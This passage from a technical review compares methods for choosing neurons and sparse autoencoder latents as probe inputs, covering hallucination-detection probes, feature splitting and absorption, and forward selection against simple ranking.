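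*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) goes one step further by refitting once after pruning. Its probe produces a halting signal from a hidden state of 5,376 dimensions. Ranking the dimensions by weight and zeroing all but 107 barely changed the probe's accuracy, from 117 to 118 correct out of 198. A new linear probe trained on those 107 dimensions then classified 39 of 48 examples correctly in leave-one-out tests, compared with 29 for the nonlinear probe on all the dimensions. This is a large improvement, but it rests on 48 examples, fewer than half the number of inputs. If any of those examples also influenced the choice of dimensions, the score contains the selection bias that Ambroise and McLachlan measured in gene studies.

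*Reasoning-Critical Neurons* searches every layer of a model at once. It uses the F-statistic to rank neurons by how well each one separates correct from incorrect answers, keeps the top 131,072, and fits a single lasso probe to them. These first two steps match those of adaptive thresholding, except that the filter keeps 128 times as many neurons. The lasso then sets most weights to zero in one fit, which may be why researchers in such studies see no need for further rounds.

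The drawback of that convenience is that a lasso fit may not produce a small set. Vankadaru and colleagues fitted a lasso to one layer in each of four language models to detect hallucinated answers to medical questions. The fits kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer. Pruning on a schedule down to a chosen k would at least show how much accuracy is lost by keeping fewer neurons.

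### Comparing selected neurons with random ones

Vankadaru and colleagues also found that selection hardly mattered beyond small sets. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each one alone separated hallucinated from correct answers, and compared the top k with k random neurons from the same layer. The top k were clearly better only when k was below about 50. By about 300, the two sets gave the same AUC, and both did better than the whole layer.

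The table gives the AUC for the best layer of each model. The last column shows what a classifier would score if it knew only which dataset a question came from. This score is calculated from the number of hallucinated and correct answers in each of the study's four datasets.

| Model | Whole layer | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
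| Meditron-7B | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.739 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.815 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

The probe on the whole layer probably does worst because the layer has between 11,008 and 14,336 neurons, while each probe had only about 17,000 training examples. A probe with that many weights can fit noise in the training data.

A simple model explains why random neurons catch up. Suppose that every neuron carries the same signal, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with variance v. A linear probe on k such neurons explains this share of the signal's variance:

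R² = k / (k + v)

If v is 5 for the selected neurons and 20 for random ones, four selected neurons explain 44% and four random ones 17%. With 50 neurons the figures are 91% and 71%, and with 300 they are 98% and 94%. Selecting better neurons reduces the number needed, but with enough neurons the probe reaches nearly the same accuracy either way. Vankadaru and colleagues found support for a shared signal of this kind. The single direction in activation space along which activations vary most gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.79.

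The last column of the table suggests that some probes could get much of their AUC by recognising the style of the question, because hallucination rates differ so much between datasets. In one dataset, the models hallucinated on 2% to 7% of questions, while in another, three of the four models hallucinated on more than half. A few hundred random neurons are surely enough to recognise question style. For PMC-LLaMA, knowing the dataset gives almost the same AUC as the probe, and within its two largest datasets, probes scored only 0.60 and 0.59, barely above chance (0.5). Llama-3.1 is the only model whose neurons clearly add a lot beyond knowing the dataset.

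Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, avoided this problem when they selected neurons. They paired each hallucinated answer with a correct one about the same type of fact, such as a person's birthplace, so the type of question gave nothing away. They worked with three general-purpose models and ranked the neurons of all layers together. Their score is a mean-difference ranking adjusted for scale:

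score = |average for hallucinated answers − average for correct answers| × length of the neuron's output weights

The averages measure the change that the layer's nonlinear step makes to the neuron's signal. Multiplying the gap by the length of the output weights estimates how far the neuron moves the layer's output, which makes neurons with different ranges more comparable.

They first selected as many neurons as the model's hidden state has dimensions (several thousand) and compared them with other sets of the same size. The table gives the AUC of a linear probe on held-out questions.

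| Neurons in the probe | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low scores but high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked neurons in all three models, although the score is somewhat informative, since the lowest-ranked neurons do no better than guessing. The random sets probably did better because the top-ranked neurons are partly redundant. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons in later layers carry overlapping information, so a random set, which draws on every layer, may contain a greater variety of useful signals. Any filter that scores neurons one at a time misses this overlap. Pruning with refits or forward selection might correct the problem, but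 neither study tried them.

Selection helped more with small sets of neurons. Derogar Odolou and colleagues trained new probes on two other sets of questions, using the neurons they had chosen on the paired questions, so the test questions had no influence on the choice. At sizes from 4 to 256, they compared each set with 250 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model at every size, with the largest advantage at the smallest sizes. A linear probe on only 16 selected neurons did better than one on the model's entire final hidden state. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and there was none for Qwen at any size.

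These results help explain why different searches can return different neurons and still produce equally good probes. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked each model's neurons in two ways, by raw activation after the nonlinear step and by an estimate of the neuron's contribution to the layer's output. The two measures gave nearly the same AUC, but their lists of the top 50 neurons shared between one and four neurons, depending on the model.

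## Forward selection of sparse autoencoder features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the three in Pythia-1B whose sum detects "social security". To get cleaner inputs for a probe, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. If each latent responds to one thing, a probe should need only a few of them, but the search has to cover many more latents than neurons.

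### Latents as probe inputs

The autoencoder computes the latents f from the activations a, then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

f = σ(W_enc × a + b_enc)

rebuilt activations = W_dec × f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b so that the rebuilt activations are close to the originals while few latents are active. In a ReLU autoencoder, σ sets negative scores to zero, and a penalty on the sum of the latents keeps most of them inactive. In a Top-K autoencoder, σ keeps only the K largest scores, where K is a setting of the autoencoder and is separate from k, the number of probe inputs. For both types, L0 measures sparsity as the average number of active latents per input.

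Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested such latents on a simple label, a token's first letter. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for each layer. For each letter, one or two latents stood out. The researchers chose the best single latent in two ways, by its weight in a lasso probe and by the similarity between its encoder weights and a probe trained on the raw activations. The two methods gave nearly identical F1 scores, and the researchers suggest that any reasonable method would usually find the same latent. The methods tested on BERT's neurons agreed much less. Still, no autoencoder's best latent matched the F1 of the probe on the raw activations.

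### A stopping rule that counts latents

To see whether a letter needs more than one latent, Chanin and colleagues add latents to the probe one at a time.

1. Fit a logistic probe with a lasso penalty to all the latents, and rank them by absolute weight.
2. Train an ordinary probe on the top latent, then on the top two, and so on up to 15, and record each probe's F1.
3. Count another latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

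This is a limited form of forward selection because the first fit fixes the order and no later step compares the candidates again. It takes 16 fits per letter, whereas a full forward search for 15 of 16,384 latents would take 245,655.

The rule is meant to detect feature splitting, in which several latents divide up a feature that a smaller autoencoder represents with one. In one autoencoder, one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Adding a second latent raised the F1 for this letter by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter "N", no added latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01.

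Chanin and colleagues report that any margin between 0.01 and 0.05 works well, and they chose 0.03 as the middle of that range. For the letter "L", all these margins give a count of two, while a margin of 0.1 would give one. The margin matters more when a feature splits into many small pieces. Suppose that m latents share a feature equally, that none of them ever fires on a negative example, and that the probe answers "yes" whenever a chosen latent fires. With j latents, precision is 1 and recall is j/m, so

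F1 = 2j / (m + j)

The table shows how many latents the rule would count if it could add as many as it liked.

| Latents sharing the feature | Margin 0.01 | Margin 0.03 | Margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 1 |
| 100 | 41 | 1 | 1 |

A count of one can therefore mean either that a single latent captures the feature or that no latent captures much of it. The F1 of the first latent distinguishes the two cases, since it would be only 0.02 for a feature split across 100 latents.

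Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found splits this fine on the same first-letter task in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (this Zhang is not the author of FoBa). They took the tokens on which a letter's latent fired in an autoencoder with about 4,000 latents, then looked for latents in one with about 65,000 that fired mostly on those tokens. At an L0 of 40, they found a median of 579 such latents per letter, which together covered 75% of the tokens.

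By design, the rule omits some latents that carry a small part of a feature. In Chanin and colleagues' study, one latent fires on most tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". Another latent fires on "short" and carries both the first-letter information and the word's meaning. They call this feature absorption. It arises because the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with one latent or two, and the sparsity objective favors one. Adding the "short" latent to the probe would hardly change F1, so the rule leaves it out.

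Chanin and colleagues then measure absorption by finding tokens that the probe on raw activations classifies correctly but on which no counted latent fires, and testing whether a single other latent has taken over. If the margin were too high, the rule would leave out the capital "L" latent, and ordinary splitting would probably look like absorption. If it were too low, the rule could count absorbing latents as splits and hide some absorption.

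### Three ways to combine latents

A latent is often either on or off, so a researcher can combine several without training a probe. One rule predicts "yes" only if all the chosen latents are active, and another predicts "yes" if any of them is. The usual probe instead compares a weighted sum of the latents with a threshold. A greedy search can add different latents depending on the rule.

Suppose 10 of 100 tokens start with "L". Latent A fires on 8 of them and on 7 others with "L" in second position. Its F1 is 0.64, higher than that of any other latent, so the search selects it first under every rule. The table shows the F1 after adding each of the three remaining latents to A.

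| Latent added | Fires on "L" tokens | Fires on other tokens | All active | Any active | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 of the 8 that A finds | 2 of A's 7 errors, and 10 others | **0.74** | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| C | the 2 that A misses | none | 0 | **0.74** | 0.74 |
| D | none | A's 7 errors | 0 | 0.64 | **0.89** |

The search adds B if all latents must be active, C if any one is enough, and D if the probe takes a weighted sum of them. Requiring another latent to be active removes false alarms, while accepting another latent recovers missed tokens. D helps the weighted sum because only that rule can count an active latent as evidence against the label. The first two rules stop at an F1 of 0.74 because no further latent helps, while the weighted sum adds C after D and reaches an F1 of 1 with three latents.

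Latent A resembles the latents that Zhang and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they looked at the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. This latent also fired on 25% to 90% of the tokens with the letter second but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of the tokens with the letter in neither position.

To find the latents that represent a letter, they started with the one most aligned with a probe for that letter. They then added up to 10 more from the 20 most aligned, each only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03 under "any active". In a separate test, they started from the same first latent and added up to four more under "all active", each time choosing the one that raised the training F1 most. The table gives results on held-out tokens, averaged over the 26 letters.

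| Autoencoder | L0 | Precision of first latent | F1 of first latent | F1 after adding up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000 latents | 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Top-K, 65,000 latents | 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Top-K, 65,000 latents | 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Top-K, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The search helped most where the first latent had low precision. In the second row, the first latent is already precise but misses most of the letter's tokens, and requiring more latents to be active cannot recover them. The "any active" rule can, but only slowly, because about 79 latents per letter absorb tokens in that autoencoder, and each accounts for only about 1% of the tokens that the main latents miss. A margin of 0.03 would exclude nearly all of these latents.

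Requiring all latents to be active can also miss much of the feature itself. If three latents each fire independently on 80% of a letter's tokens, all three fire together on only 51%. In another version of the search, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a latent only if the combination still covers at least 70% of the letter's tokens. This version requires no minimum gain in F1 and stops when F1 no longer improves or after 10 latents.

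### Forward selection against simple ranking

For most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues rank the latents by their individual F1 scores instead of using a greedy search. They then combine the top N under "all active", trying different values of N. In an appendix, they compare this ranking with other ways of choosing latents.

One set of tests uses clusters of synthetic two-dimensional points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In a ReLU autoencoder, each latent fires on one side of a straight line. One line can separate a cluster at the edge of the data, but isolating a cluster surrounded by others takes several. For a surrounded cluster, F1 rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. A Top-K latent can isolate more complicated regions because it fires only when fewer than K other latents have higher scores. With a Top-K autoencoder, F1 for the same cluster rose from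 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three.

The synthetic autoencoders are small enough to search exhaustively, since one with 16 latents has only 65,535 possible non-empty sets of latents. Zhang and colleagues compared exhaustive search with forward selection, matching pursuit (similar to the orthogonal matching pursuit described earlier, but without the refits) and F1 ranking. The best F1 from ranking was only slightly below that from exhaustive search, but ranking needed more latents to reach it. They plot these scores but don't list the values.

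The tests on real data used ten classes of photographs from the Imagenette dataset and sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled by star rating. The autoencoders were trained on vectors from an image model and a text-embedding model, with up to 128 times as many latents as inputs. Here Zhang and colleagues compared F1 ranking with forward selection, sparse logistic regression and two rankings based on recall, one of which also considers false alarms. The results depended on the type of autoencoder:

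- **ReLU:** F1 ranking reached its best score with far fewer latents than the other methods, including forward selection. That score was similar to theirs and sometimes higher.
- **Top-K:** Sparse logistic regression needed the fewest latents, but F1 ranking generally reached the highest F1.

Ranking also takes less computation. The largest Imagenette autoencoder has 98,304 latents, so ranking needs 98,304 individual scores and one more for each set size. Forward selection of 20 latents needs nearly 2 million scores. Under "all active", each score is a count of tokens or images and requires no fitted probe, but forward selection still computes about 20 times as many scores.

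Forward selection may look worse than it is, because Zhang and colleagues count the latents each method needs to reach its own best score. Suppose ranking peaks at 0.76 with 5 latents, while forward selection scores 0.765 with 5 and 0.77 with 15. They would report 5 latents for ranking and 15 for forward selection, even though forward selection does better at both sizes. If both methods use F1, they start with the same latent, so forward selection cannot have a lower training F1 with two latents. It can fall behind later because it cannot undo an early choice or because it overfits the training data. Comparing F1 at equal numbers of latents would be more informative.

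Combining latents also matters less in Top-K autoencoders. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 Imagenette and Yelp concepts reached their best score with a combination of latents. When both ReLU and Top-K autoencoders were considered, 12 of the 15 reached their best score with a single Top-K latent. Ranking latents by F1 finds the best single latent, and so does the first step of forward selection.

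Combinations of latents matter more when the autoencoder has no latent for the concept. When the training data included photographs of tench, a kind of fish, one latent in a Top-K autoencoder detected them with an F1 of 0.98. After Zhang and colleagues left tench out of the autoencoder's training, the best combination of latents still reached 0.80.

The best combinations scored lower than a linear classifier on the original vectors. On Imagenette, the classifier had an average F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for Top-K latents and 0.752 for ReLU latents. The comparison favours the classifier, which was scored on its own training data and could use every coordinate. Still, the gap suggests that the search method matters less here than the limits of the "all active" rule and of the latents themselves.

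### Selection by mean difference in large evaluations

Forward selection would take too long for large evaluations of autoencoders, which involve choosing latents for many tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B and repeated their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they kept the top 16 or 128 latents by mean difference and fitted a logistic probe with a lasso penalty. Their largest autoencoder had about a million latents, so choosing 16 by forward selection would take about 16 million fits per task.

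They tested whether the probes improved on five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUC and measured its test AUC, with and without latent-based probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes to the options slightly lowered average test AUC. Latent-based probes also gave no average improvement when training data were scarce or one class was rare. With mislabelled examples, the probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

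Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied these 113 tasks to transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. They compared transcoder latents with the layer's own neurons, keeping only the strongest activations for each token. The neurons matched or outperformed the latents in all eight comparisons. Because the study builds on the earlier benchmark, it presumably also chose inputs by mean difference.

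As with ordinary neurons, selecting latents by mean difference can miss those that help mainly in combination or that cover only a small part of the feature. In the example with tokens that start with "L", if each active latent has the value 1, the mean differences are 0.72 for A, 0.57 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.08 for D. The best weighted sum of the top three, A, B and C, has an F1 of 0.86, while A, C and D together give an F1 of 1.

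Keeping 128 latents makes both problems less likely, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that larger sets did better. The probes on raw activations don't use this filter, so the choice of latents may explain some of the gap between them and the latent-based probes. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show how much, because "all active" cannot use a latent like D, while a weighted sum can. A feasible test would be to narrow each task to the top 1,000 latents by mean difference and run forward selection within them. Choosing 16 latents would take 15,880 fits per task, or 16 fits with orthogonal matching pursuit.

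Forward selection could still pick irrelevant latents if they improved the score on the training distribution. Kantamneni and colleagues, who selected latents by mean difference, examined three tasks on which their probes did badly when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with sentences in other languages as the test. The top eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. For each task, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 rank the eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. For the third, which was to recognise politicians among historical figures, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

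A high AUC can also be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders beat neurons only at detecting particular two-word phrases, so they tested 1,500 more. The neurons still reached an average AUC of 0.988. But in the text that most strongly activated each chosen input, the transcoder's latent fired on the target phrase for 75.6% of the phrases and the neuron for almost none. A neuron can separate positive from negative test examples without responding specifically to the phrase, and forward selection guided by AUC on the same examples could choose that neuron.
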